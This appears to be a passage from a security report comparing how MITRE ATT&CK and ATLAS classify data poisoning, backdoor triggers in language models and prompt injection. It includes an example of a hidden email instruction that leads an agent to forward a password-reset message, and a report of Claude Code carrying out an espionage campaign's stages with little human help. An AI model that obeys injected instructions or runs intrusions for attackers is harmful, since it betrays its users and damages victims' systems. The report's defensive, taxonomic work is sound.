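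However, the entry's examples are phishing lures, forged job credentials, fabricated correspondence and similar content meant to deceive a person. A defender who has read them will look for text that could persuade somebody. The poisoned documents in the main experiment by Souly and colleagues ended in random tokens, which were meant to affect a model's training and would persuade nobody. Besides omitting the mechanism and the delay, the entry therefore suggests the wrong aim.

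### Prompt injection, from a passing mention to an entry

Version 20 came out on October 13, 2026, with five more Enterprise techniques and four more Enterprise sub-techniques than version 19. The release notes list no withdrawn Enterprise techniques, so these differences should equal the number of new entries. MITRE ATT&CK describes some of them as "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", which seems to cover both sides of the division. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a report on a Japanese security site, is more specific. It lists prompt injection, the removal of information through AI agents, and the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to get around a second login check.

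Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose an employee has an AI agent, a model that can use tools, to read her email and send messages for her. An attacker sends her a newsletter containing a hidden instruction for the agent to forward her latest password reset message to an outside address. When she asks the agent to summarise her inbox, it reads the newsletter too, and if the injection works, it forwards the message.

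The weakness lies in how these models take in text. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), a model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as a single stream of tokens, and nobody has a reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Prompt injection involves no training, so the employee can stop it by deleting the newsletter before the agent reads it.

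ATT&CK already mentioned prompt injection in version 19, as an example in a technique about invisible Unicode characters, which are stored in a file but do not show on the screen. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense changelog, attackers may use these characters to embed prompt injections in emails or documents. The employee's newsletter could contain a prompt injection hidden this way.

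ATLAS had a full entry, *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051), for malicious inputs that make a language model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring part of its original instructions and following the attacker's. It has three sub-techniques. *Direct* (AML.T0051.000) covers text that attackers type themselves as users of the model. *Indirect* (AML.T0051.001) covers text that reaches the model through a separate channel, such as a website or a database. *Triggered* (AML.T0051.002) covers injections, typically against agents, that are set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment.

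| | ATT&CK version 19 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the catalogue | An example under hidden Unicode characters | A technique with three sub-techniques |
| Where the text comes from | Emails or documents | The attacker's own input, websites, databases or the victim's environment |
| What it does to the model | Not explained | Makes it set aside its instructions and follow the attacker's |
| Attacker's immediate goal | Hiding the text from people and simple scanners | A foothold, a way past the model's defences, privileged commands or misuse of the model |

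The two descriptions would lead defenders to check different things. A defender using the version 19 text would scan files for invisible characters and miss an injection written in visible English, which can work just as well. A defender using the ATLAS entry would check which outside text the model reads and what the model can do afterwards.

A separate ATT&CK entry is an improvement on a passing mention, but it doesn't necessarily cover the same behavior as the ATLAS entry with the same name. The ATLAS entry covers a person who persuades a public chatbot to produce harmful content. If the ATT&CK entry requires a step towards getting into or moving around a company's systems, it excludes that person and is narrower. Without that requirement, the two could be equivalent. Anyone mapping one entry to the other has to settle this before stating how they relate.

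The ATLAS sub-techniques Indirect and Triggered overlap. The newsletter is an indirect injection because it reaches the model by email, but it also fits the description of a triggered one because it does nothing until the employee asks for a summary. An analyst who has to pick one will lose information. The word "triggered" can also cause confusion with data poisoning. A backdoor's trigger activates behaviour that the model learned in training, whereas a prompt injection's trigger causes the agent to read or act on text that somebody has left for it. An analyst who mapped one to the other would send investigators to the training data when they should be looking in the inbox, or the reverse.

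An entry can also fall short in its detection advice. Since version 18, ATT&CK has divided this advice into detection strategies, which set out a general approach to spotting a technique, and analytics, which adapt that approach to particular platforms (SecurityWeek, *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, 2025). The number of Enterprise strategies rose by six, from 697 in version 19 to 703 in version 20, for nine new entries. Unless one strategy serves several entries, at least three were added without their own.

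Useful advice on prompt injection would concern the agent's permissions as much as the text it reads. Help Net Security reports the researcher Simon Willison's rule of thumb against any agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The employee's email agent does all three. Meta's version of the rule allows an agent only two of the three unless a human approves its actions. Such limits would also reduce the damage a poisoned model could do as an agent, but they would not help its developer find the documents that poisoned it.

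Neither MITRE's overview of version 20 nor 三村's summary mentions data poisoning. This is only weak evidence that ATT&CK has no entry for it, because both are short. Even if each addition 三村 names is a separate entry, six of the nine are unaccounted for. MITRE also revises existing entries, as it did when it added skill files to a supply-chain sub-technique, and it could mention training data in the same way. Anyone who wants to report a gap has to check the text of the new and revised entries.

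### Whether observed use explains the choice

ATT&CK's preference for techniques that real attackers have used could explain why it added prompt injection when it did. Its sister catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, added an entry called Triggered and a technique for taking data out through an agent's tools in October 2025, a year before ATT&CK version 20. The evidence improved during that year. In March 2026, the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) warned US state and local governments that attackers were already testing prompt injection to steal information and get into systems. According to Help Net Security, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, catalogued plausible threats to AI agents in 2025 and then cited breach reports and vendor advisories for nearly every category in 2026. OWASP linked prompt injection to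 six of its ten categories of agent risk.

Most of what sounds like poisoning in the same OWASP report is tampering with code. In March 2026 a malicious version of LiteLLM, a software package that connects agent programs to language models, was available for three hours, and users downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. The publisher of another package, postmark-mcp, released fifteen clean versions and then added one line that copied out data. Help Net Security describes such attacks as ways to "poison something the agent trusts". ATT&CK's Supply Chain Compromise covers them well, but they are not evidence of data poisoning in the wild.

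A ranking of risks, unlike a list that requires observed use, can include an attack because it would be serious, even if hardly anyone has tried it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's separate ranking for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first and data and model poisoning further down. According to the article, OWASP puts data poisoning and model tampering in one category but describes attackers who poison retrieval results under another, so the "poisoning" label needs checking.

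Observed use cannot fully explain MITRE's choices, though, because the corruption of Tay and the doctored VirusTotal samples were real cases, and MITRE could have written a poisoning technique years ago if such cases were enough. A better explanation also includes ATT&CK's scope. A prompt injection against an agent can lead directly to actions that ATT&CK was built to describe, such as stealing a password or sending files out of a network. When an attacker poisons web pages, the victim must first train a model on them.

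How easily security teams can rehearse an attack may also affect whether ATT&CK includes it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has prepared scripts that let these teams imitate attacks on AI systems, and its first scenarios were prompt injections against company chatbots. A team can run one of these in an afternoon and see immediately whether its alarms go off, but to rehearse the running example it would have to train a model. ATT&CK grew out of exercises like the chatbot scenarios, in which a team imitates an attack and checks whether it is detected, so the people who run them are a natural audience for techniques that can be tested this way. This is an inference from how MITRE has used ATT&CK, and MITRE has not given it as a reason.

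### How a general catalogue can grow

The most direct way to add poisoning to ATT&CK would be a new technique. MITRE could define it as altering data that someone will use to train a model, state that the effect appears only after training, and advise defenders to examine the training data. The entry would then record the mechanism and the delay. Two sub-techniques could also record where the poisoning occurs, one for material planted on public websites and one for material an intruder adds to a private collection.

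Choosing the tactic is the hard part. Planting web pages looks like Resource Development, except that the attacker is not preparing for a break-in. Impact, the tactic for damaging or manipulating a victim's systems and data, suits a poisoner who wants a spam filter to fail, but a backdoor that has not been triggered has had no impact yet. MITRE could list both tactics, but analysts would then have to decide which one applied in each case. The intruder's sub-technique would also cover the same act as Stored Data Manipulation, so MITRE would need to tell analysts when to use each.

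Widening an existing definition takes less work. Adding "training data" to the list of targets in Supply Chain Compromise would take two words, and a developer with a poisoned model would then at least find a page that mentions the problem, though its advice would still concern software. The change could also make teams' coverage charts misleading. Suppose a company has tested its defences against malicious software updates and marked the technique as covered. If MITRE then widens the entry to include poisoned data, the chart will still show the technique as covered, although the company has tested nothing new. MITRE gives each ATT&CK entry a version number and lists major and minor changes at every release, but a careful team will notice the problem only if its chart records which version of the entry it tested against.

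MITRE has used a third solution for phones and for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as power plants. Each has its own matrix, with separate tactics and techniques. In version 20, the mobile matrix has 78 techniques and 47 sub-techniques, and the industrial one has 78 and 26. Having separate matrices allows the entries to take a form that suits their subject. The industrial matrix lists 18 assets, the kinds of equipment that an attack can affect, and MITRE ATT&CK now considers them in its detection strategies. The mobile strategies account for how little defenders can see on Android and iOS. A matrix for AI could treat a training collection, a set of weights and a deployed model as assets, and the poisoned web page would no longer have to be described as an event on a Windows computer.

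ATLAS already does much of this outside ATT&CK. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says ATLAS was created because traditional security models, though still essential, do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The drawback is that a single attack can span both catalogues. If an intruder steals a password and then edits a folder of training documents, the theft belongs in ATT&CK and the edit in ATLAS. A team that uses only ATT&CK will still file the edit under Stored Data Manipulation.

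No existing entry is close enough to be widened to cover the web pages, so they need either a new technique or a separate catalogue that ATT&CK users know to consult.

### When every observation has an identifier

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own data, shows that a mapping can be complete and still leave out what matters most. The study concerns attackers who use AI, not attacks on AI. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, the researchers summarised what the user had done, extracted the techniques and assigned them to entries in version 18 of ATT&CK. All 13,873 resulting observations fitted an entry.

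The most common family was Develop Capabilities, mainly writing malware, which 574 of the accounts (69%) had used Claude for. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network. The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or possible damage. Accounts involved in lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly with the score (0.27).

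One case stands out: GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The group scored 100, yet its ATT&CK profile had 30 techniques, fewer than the profiles of several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration. The group had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a set of hacking tools, and the agent carried out attacks, chose its next steps and moved from one stage to another with little human help. ATT&CK had identifiers for the individual stages but none for an AI system running them in sequence.

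The perfect score is limited evidence of ATT&CK's coverage, because the researchers chose accounts they knew enough about to map to ATT&CK. Accounts whose behaviour was hard to describe in its terms may never have entered the sample. The risk score is Anthropic's own and counts the model's contribution to the harm, so a group that let the model do most of the work was likely to score high. The study therefore provides better evidence that operations with similar ATT&CK profiles can differ than it does of how dangerous autonomy is.

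MITRE could also reply that orchestration isn't a technique. If AI changes the speed of an attack but not the actions in it, a list of those actions is correct without mentioning who or what performed them. Version 19, which came out after the study's data ended, has a campaign entry for the GTG-1002 operation (C0062, according to Hermes Codex). Readers can learn from that entry that an AI system ran the attack, but they can't learn this from the 30 technique identifiers alone, which are what coverage charts and most mappings use.

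Similarly, an analyst who interprets version 19 generously can find entries for writing the pages, renting a server and publishing. These cover everything the attacker did in the running example, but not the developer's training run.

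## How ATLAS classifies data poisoning

ATLAS covers the fact that a model learns from the attacker's text, which every ATT&CK write-up of the running example leaves out. Its main poisoning entry captures more of the attack than ATT&CK's general entries combined. But an analyst still needs at least four entries to record the whole attack, and the entry for the trigger does not officially apply to language models.

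### From threat matrix to ATLAS

MITRE built ATLAS with Microsoft and a group of industry and academic contributors, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page by the security training company CyberDefenders. It started in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it in 2021 as ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. According to MITRE's release notes, *October 2021* (2021), ATLAS then had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies, and 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK. The other two are now called AI Model Access (getting to use or inspect the model) and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack tailored to it).

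The catalogue had grown to 66 techniques by September 2025, when MITRE released version 5.0.0. The May 2026 release listed 101 techniques under 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026). Much of the recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, name 16 contributors, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. They credit the project with adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and with moving ATLAS to monthly releases. Attacks on language models and agents were one of the project's main subjects.

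The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has the same 16 tactics, but on July 31 MITRE rewrote the main entry on data poisoning and replaced the entry on publishing poisoned data. Some websites, including MITRE's D3FEND site, still show the older wording and identifiers.

### The poisoning entries

The table lists the relevant entries in the July release, with the tactics MITRE assigns to each entry in its case studies. "Maturity" is MITRE's grade for the evidence behind a technique, rising from feasible to demonstrated to realized.

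| Entry | Identifier | What it covers | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 | Manipulating data used to train or fine-tune a model | Persistence | Realized |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | AML.T0115.000 | Releasing poisoned data for others to train on | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | AML.T0010.002 | Compromising a victim's data sources or outside labelling service | Initial Access | Realized |
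| Manipulate AI Model: Poison AI Model | AML.T0018.000 | Changing a model's weights or interfering with its training | AI Attack Staging or Persistence | Demonstrated |
| Craft Adversarial Data: Insert Backdoor Trigger | AML.T0043.004 | Adding a trigger to the input of a finished model | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| Erode Dataset Integrity | AML.T0059 | Poisoning a dataset so that it becomes less useful or trusted | Impact | Demonstrated |
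| Erode AI Model Integrity | AML.T0031 | Degrading a model so that people lose confidence in it | Impact | Realized |
| RAG Poisoning | AML.T0070 | Planting content that a model will retrieve while answering | Persistence | Demonstrated |

The earlier version of MITRE's main entry, *Poison Training Data*, was narrower than data poisoning. It described attackers who modify existing data or labels to plant a weakness that a trigger activates later. Read literally, this left out an attacker who adds new documents, as in the running example, or one who ruins a spam filter without planting a backdoor. The new definition's scope is close to that of data poisoning. It covers adding, removing and modifying samples, changing labels, and manipulating feedback or the way the developer collects data. MITRE now lists backdoors as one possible result, along with targeted errors, unsafe behaviour and generally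 poor performance.

MITRE's ATLAS used to classify publishing poisoned data as a separate technique, AML.T0019 (*Publish Poisoned Datasets*), which covered both new datasets and doctored copies of existing open ones. In the July release, AML.T0019 no longer appears in its place in the list, and the new sub-technique AML.T0115.000 covers the same act. Teams that have used the old identifier in incident reports or coverage charts will have to replace it.

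The line between poisoning data and poisoning a model is less clear. MITRE's description of Poison AI Model includes "training the model on poisoned data", which sounds like the result of Training Data Poisoning. A sensible way to separate them is by who trains the model. Poison AI Model fits if the attacker trains a model on bad data and offers it for download, while Training Data Poisoning fits if the attacker supplies only the data and an unsuspecting developer does the training. But neither of MITRE's definitions makes this distinction, so two analysts could label the same backdoor differently and both cite MITRE's text.

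The two "Erode" entries describe the attacker's goal more than the method. Erode Dataset Integrity is for attackers who want people to distrust a dataset and waste effort correcting it, but the attacker in the running example needs the developer to trust the dataset enough to train on it. Erode AI Model Integrity fits a spam filter that has become useless, but it hardly fits a model that behaves normally until someone enters a secret phrase.

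RAG Poisoning affects documents that a model retrieves while answering, rather than its training data, so it isn't data poisoning as defined here. ATLAS also uses "poisoning" for placing malicious instructions or code in agent tools, which doesn't involve training either. Searching ATLAS for "poison" therefore returns several attacks that require quite different investigations.

### The running example in ATLAS

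Suppose the attacker begins by buying an expired domain. ATLAS covers this under the sub-technique Domains (AML.T0008.002), where MITRE mentions nearly the same purpose: taking over expired domains listed in a large dataset and replacing their content with poisoned examples. Writing the documents falls under Training Data Poisoning. Putting them online falls under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets, if a few hundred web pages count as a dataset. MITRE's definition mainly concerns repositories and file-sharing services, but MITRE applies the entry to material on purchased domains in a case study, so the looser reading seems safe.

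When the crawler collects the pages, the poison enters through AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data, if the open web counts as one of the developer's sources. The training run has no separate entry because the developer carries it out. However, ATLAS already records a victim's action in User Execution (AML.T0011), which covers attackers who rely on someone else to load or run a harmful file or model. MITRE could write a similar entry for attackers who rely on a developer to train on harmful data. For now, ATLAS describes the training in the text of Training Data Poisoning.

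The trigger is the hardest step to record. MITRE restricts Insert Backdoor Trigger to predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score, and describes the trigger as "perceptual". The patch that BadNets added to images fits this entry well. A trigger phrase typed into a language model serves the same purpose but falls outside the entry. It doesn't fit under prompt injection either, because the phrase contains no instructions. If a user types the phrase unknowingly, User Execution comes close, since MITRE includes "malicious AI behavior" among that technique's effects.

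The table scores the entries on the five properties, as was done for ATT&CK.

| ATLAS entry | Relation of the step to the entry | Place | Mechanism | Delay | Aim | What a defender can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains (AML.T0008.002) | Overlapping | Kept | In part | Lost | Lost | In part (expired domains in a dataset) |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000) | Narrower, if web pages are a "dataset" | In part | Kept | In part | Lost | In part (altered samples or labels) |
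| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Narrower | In part | Kept | Kept | Kept | In part (changed behaviour) |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Narrower, if the web is a "source" | In part | In part | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Unrelated as written | Lost | In part | In part | In part | In part (trigger in the input) |

The ATLAS entry for Training Data Poisoning describes how the attack works, which none of the general ATT&CK entries do. It also accounts for the delay between the poisoning and its effects. MITRE explains that the behaviour may remain in the model after the poisoned data has become inaccessible, so an investigator can learn from the entry that a missing web page does not rule out poisoning.

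The entry is less clear about where attackers can introduce poisoned data. MITRE gives two routes, direct access to the training pipeline and the supply chain, but doesn't say that an ordinary website can be part of a supply chain. The entry also gives little help with detection. ATLAS techniques have no equivalent of ATT&CK's required field for data sources, and MITRE puts defensive advice in separate mitigation entries, such as one on cleaning training data. The technique entry doesn't mention that a backdoored model can pass its standard tests.

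An intruder who steals a password and edits the developer's training folder is much easier to record. ATLAS has its own Valid Accounts entry (AML.T0012) for the login, and its Training Data Poisoning entry explicitly includes attackers who alter data after getting into a training pipeline. A security team following ATT&CK's Stored Data Manipulation entry would restore the files from a backup. The ATLAS poisoning entry also gives the team a reason to check which models were trained on the altered files.

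### Tay, VirusTotal and the expired domains

An ATLAS case study breaks an attack into steps, each with a technique, a tactic, a short explanation and a pointer to the next step. It therefore preserves the order of events, unlike a bare list of ATT&CK techniques.

MITRE records the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in four steps and attributes it to users of the message board 4chan.

1. The attackers reach the model by sending it Twitter messages (AI-Enabled Product or Service, under AI Model Access).
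2. Tay uses its conversations as training data, which gives them a way in (AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data, under Initial Access).
3. They fill the data with abusive language, partly through a "repeat after me" command that made Tay repeat anything (Training Data Poisoning, under Persistence).
4. Tay begins to produce such language unprompted, in conversations with innocent users (Erode AI Model Integrity, under Impact).

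The encoding is right on the essentials, including that Tay learned from its users. The second step is the weakest, because a supply chain normally involves a supplier and here the attackers talked to the product directly. MITRE probably chose the entry because ATLAS has nothing closer for a system that trains on its own conversations. The evidence of poisoning is the later, unprompted abuse in the fourth step rather than the "repeat after me" replies, since a bot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything.

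The ATLAS case study closest to the running example is a second one, in which researchers looked for weaknesses in a web-scale dataset. The dataset was a list of web addresses, each pointing to one piece of data. The researchers downloaded the list, found addresses on expired domains, and bought those domains. Anyone who later downloaded the data from those addresses would receive whatever the researchers chose to put there.

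MITRE then records that an adversary "could" create poisoned data and "could" upload it. The researchers did neither. They counted requests to their domains, which showed that people were still downloading the dataset. The case study continues with Erode Dataset Integrity and ends with Erode AI Model Integrity, where MITRE writes that poisoning as little as 0.01% of the data is enough for a successful attack. The exercise showed that an adversary could deliver poisoned data this way, but the poisoning itself was hypothetical, so CyberDefenders' claim that the ATLAS case studies are real attacks and "not hypotheticals" is too strong.

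Developers should not treat the 0.01% figure as a safety threshold, because a far smaller share of poisoned data was enough in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

Oddly, the case study does not include AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data. Third-party websites supply the data here, so the technique fits this case far better than it fits Tay. Anyone searching ATLAS for supply-chain cases by that technique would find Tay but miss the case involving expired domains.

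The VirusTotal case is a real incident, but MITRE's summary doesn't establish whether the attempted poisoning succeeded. In 2020, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a tool called metame to produce many variants of a single file and had submitted them to VirusTotal within a short time. The variants shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had the same compile time. Some would not run, yet they were still classified as that ransomware. The summary gives good evidence that someone put misleading samples into a source from which security companies learn, but it does not identify a model that learned from them and then made worse decisions.

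### Whether a backdoor is a form of persistence

In both the Tay and the expired-domain cases, MITRE places Training Data Poisoning under Persistence. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, also listed the earlier version under Resource Development. Resource Development means preparing for an attack, whereas Persistence, in both ATLAS and ATT&CK, means keeping a foothold the attacker already has, for example after the victim restarts a computer or changes a password.

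Data poisoning arguably belongs under Persistence, because a backdoor in a model's weights survives restarts, password changes, and the removal of the poisoned page. If the model is an agent with access to company files, someone who knows the trigger may be able to direct it months later, much as an intruder could return through a hidden account. MITRE's description of the tactic gives poisoned training data as an example of what attackers leave behind.

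But the attacker in the running example has no foothold to maintain. The planted behaviour persists in the model, but he has never been inside the developer's systems, and a model that switches to German does not let him in. In the expired-domain case, MITRE lists the Persistence step before the step in which the poisoned data goes online, so no victim has received anything yet. A security team reading the tactics in order would conclude that the attacker was already established in somebody's network.

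Tay fits only a little better. The attackers did have access to the bot before they changed it, but Microsoft took it down within a day.

AI Attack Staging would be a better tactic for the web pages. MITRE describes it as preparing an attack on the target model and gives "poisoning the target model" as an example. The tactic doesn't require a foothold, and some of its techniques happen where the victim cannot see them. MITRE already places Poison AI Model under AI Attack Staging in one case study and under Persistence in another. It could do the same for data poisoning, and keep Persistence for intruders who poison a training collection so that they can return after losing their password.

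### Several entries and no sub-techniques

Splitting one attack across several entries has practical advantages. Buying a domain, publishing a page and entering a trigger are separate acts, and the attacker may stop after any of them. Different teams can also detect them, since the team that assembles the training data can check for expired domains, while the team that runs the finished model is more likely to see a strange output. A single entry for the whole attack would also be a poor fit for cases such as Tay, which involved no published dataset or trigger.

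Dividing an attack among several entries matters less when the entries link to one another. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets links to Training Data Poisoning and AI Supply Chain Compromise, so a reader can follow the poisoned data from the website to the model. The main entry used to name Insert Backdoor Trigger, but the July version mentions only backdoors "activated by specific inputs", without a link. An analyst who starts from poisoned data and follows the links in these definitions will therefore not reach the trigger. Insert Backdoor Trigger itself refers to Poison AI Model, not to data poisoning.

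Training Data Poisoning has no sub-techniques, although Manipulate AI Model has four. The usual kinds of poisoning would be awkward to list as sub-techniques because they are named for the attacker's aims or limits rather than methods, and a clean-label backdoor would belong under two of them. This is a likely reason for leaving them out, though MITRE does not give it in the entry.

AML.T0020 covers both Tay, which produced obvious abuse within hours, and a hidden backdoor in a pretrained model, which could go unnoticed for years. The two call for different responses, but a report that contains only the identifier does not distinguish them. NIST's finer classes do, because they sort poisoning by its goal.

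MITRE could improve this classification by adding sub-techniques that separate public websites from private collections, as in the possible ATT&CK technique, and a third for misuse of a system that learns from its users. ATLAS would then no longer have to classify Tay as a supply-chain attack. It could record the attacker's aim in a separate field, as it already does with maturity, instead of sorting by it.

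### Documented attacks and new ones

Cisco, the network equipment company, criticised ATLAS in December 2025 for relying on documented attacks and so lagging behind new ones. The maturity levels, which MITRE had introduced three months earlier, partly address this criticism. According to MITRE, a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, so a published experiment can be enough for ATLAS to include it without a known attack on a real system. Membership inference, for example, has an entry at this level.

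Monthly releases shorten only the delay between the editors' decision and its publication, so older entries can stay out of date unless someone reviews them. For example, MITRE last modified Insert Backdoor Trigger in May 2026, after the move to monthly releases, but the entry still covers only predictive AI. Souly and colleagues had planted trigger-activated backdoors in language models in 2025, and MITRE's own Training Data Poisoning entry applies to generative AI and mentions backdoors. The attack was thoroughly documented by then, so Cisco's explanation does not account for this gap.

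The maturity levels can also mislead, because each one applies to a whole entry. Training Data Poisoning is "realized", presumably because of incidents such as Tay. A developer could easily conclude that attackers have planted backdoors in language models through public web pages, which neither Tay nor VirusTotal shows. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets is "demonstrated", but the researchers in the expired-domain exercise published no poison. Separate entries for separate kinds of poisoning would let MITRE grade each on its own evidence. Until then, to find out how well established a particular attack is, a developer has to read the case studies and distinguish what the researchers did from what an adversary "could" have done.

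## How ATLAS entries are linked to ATT&CK entries

Many entries in the ATLAS data files contain a reference to an ATT&CK entry, which helps security teams connect their records when they record one attack partly in each taxonomy. But the references do not indicate how the two entries are related. Some link equivalent entries, and others link entries that only overlap. One reference has also changed its meaning since April 2026, because MITRE reused an old ATT&CK identifier for a new tactic.

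### What a reference contains

In version 5.1.0 of the data for MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the field that links an entry to ATT&CK is named "ATT&CK-reference". By the July 2026 release, MITRE had renamed it "attack-reference". In both versions, the field holds only the identifier of an ATT&CK entry, such as TA0003, and the address of that entry's page. It doesn't record the type of relation or which version of ATT&CK the editors meant. Because of the renaming, a program that searches the July file for the old name will find no references.

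Every ATLAS tactic except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging has a reference to an ATT&CK entry, but only some techniques do. In version 5.1.0, Active Scanning and Search Victim-Owned Websites refer to ATT&CK techniques with the same names, while Search Application Repositories, which covers searching app stores for products that use AI, has no reference.

A missing reference is weak evidence that two entries are unrelated. The ATLAS technique Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) covers attackers who read published research to learn how a victim uses AI. Its three sub-techniques cover journals and conference proceedings, preprint repositories, and technical blogs. In the July release, the parent technique and the sub-techniques for preprints and blogs all refer to ATT&CK's T1596. The journal sub-technique has no reference, although looking up a company's papers in a journal is hardly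 different from looking them up on a preprint server. None of the three sub-techniques had a reference in version 5.1.0, so MITRE probably added two and overlooked the third.

MITRE's README for the data does not explain the field. According to the copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, it describes ATLAS as modelled on ATT&CK and says the tactics and techniques of the two "can be complementary". That word fits entries that supplement each other better than entries that are equivalent.

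The references to T1596 show more conclusively that not every reference means "equal". The preprint and blog sub-techniques both refer to T1596, so if both references meant "equal", the two sub-techniques would be equal to each other. But an attacker can read a company's blog without opening a preprint. A reader has to compare the entries to find out which references stand for some other relation.

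### Inherited tactics with new wording

The references between tactics reflect the history of ATLAS, since MITRE (2021) imported the original shared tactics from version 9 of ATT&CK Enterprise. The 14 current records all date from later, ten from January 2022 and the most recent, Lateral Movement, from October 2025.

In ATT&CK, each tactic has a one-sentence definition of what the adversary is trying to do. MITRE reworded most of the definitions for AI in the tactics that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK. Only Resource Development, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access have the same sentence in both catalogues. To compare the rest, we can treat a tactic as the set of all attack steps that serve its goal. The table does this for five tactics, using the definitions from MITRE ATT&CK and the ATLAS data.

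| Tactic | Goal in ATT&CK | Goal in ATLAS | Relation of ATLAS to ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | The same | Equal |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | Keep a foothold through AI artifacts or software | Narrower |
| Exfiltration | Steal data | Steal AI artifacts or other information about the AI system | Narrower |
| Initial Access | Get into the victim's network | Gain access to the AI system, which may be a phone or a sensor | Overlapping |
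| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | Do the same to AI systems and their data, or erode confidence in them | Overlapping |

Persistence is the tactic that matters most for poisoning, because MITRE files Training Data Poisoning under it in its case studies. ATLAS adds "via AI artifacts or software" to the ATT&CK definition, where AI artifacts include datasets and models. This makes the ATLAS tactic narrower, because the ATT&CK definition already covers any means of keeping a foothold, including poisoned data, though few ATT&CK users would think of it. An intruder who leaves behind a backdoored model that he can command later fits both definitions, but one who notes down a second employee's password fits only the ATT&CK definition, because a password is neither an AI artifact nor software.

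MITRE does not always apply its definition so strictly. In the case study on expired domains, it places the poisoning under Persistence although no one has a foothold to maintain. If such cases count, the ATLAS tactic includes steps that the ATT&CK tactic does not, and the two only partly overlap. For the poisoned web pages, the reference to TA0003 therefore omits where the act takes place and misstates its immediate aim.

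It is useful to record that an ATLAS entry was derived from ATT&CK, but this is separate from the five mapping relations. Credential Access and Impact both came from ATT&CK. Credential Access is still equal to its source, while Impact now has a different scope. A reference that recorded only "derived from" would be accurate for both, but readers would have to compare the entries themselves.

### References between techniques

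AML.T0000 does not even seem to derive from the ATT&CK entry it references. An early copy of the ATLAS entries in the format of MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, lists MITRE as the author and calls the technique "Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials". MITRE later gave it the name of ATT&CK's T1596. The editors seem to have written the entry for ATLAS, then noticed the resemblance and matched the names.

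The two techniques share a name but overlap only slightly. The ATT&CK technique, T1596, mainly covers records of a victim's network, such as domain registrations, security certificates and the results of internet-wide scans. The ATLAS technique, AML.T0000, covers research papers and blog posts. Searching a preprint server for a victim's papers could fall under both, since a preprint server is loosely a technical database, but reading a company's blog or looking up its domain registration falls under only one.

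This affects what a defender does. Suppose an attacker wants to poison a company's spam filter and learns from a paper by the company's engineers that the filter retrains weekly on messages that users report. A defender who reads the ATLAS entry has a reason to review what the engineers publish, but one who follows the reference to T1596 will check what the company's domain and certificate records reveal, which would not have helped against this attack.

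No general ATT&CK technique shares the name of Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), so how a mapper links it depends on which part of the entry they have in mind. One candidate is Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001), which partly overlaps with it. Both entries cover an intruder who edits a developer's training folder. Only the ATLAS entry covers an attacker who publishes web pages to poison training data, and only the ATT&CK entry covers a nurse who alters a patient's record to hide a mistake. Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) is another candidate, but it also only partly overlaps with AML.T0020, since it includes malicious software updates.

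The label "overlapping" would be correct for both links but would not help an analyst choose between them. A short note on what the linked entries share would help. The link to T1565.001 could have the note "use when an intruder alters stored training data", and the link to T1195 could have "use when poisoned data reaches customers through a supplier's model". An analyst with a poisoned model and no sign of a break-in would then know to try T1195. Neither ATT&CK page would describe how the poisoning works, so the analyst would still need the ATLAS entry as well.

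Links from ATT&CK to ATLAS are probably needed more than links from ATLAS to ATT&CK. Someone who starts with ATLAS already knows that the attack involves training. An analyst who finds altered files and opens ATT&CK's Stored Data Manipulation page may not know this, and the reference field cannot help because it appears only in the ATLAS entry.

### When TA0005 changed its meaning

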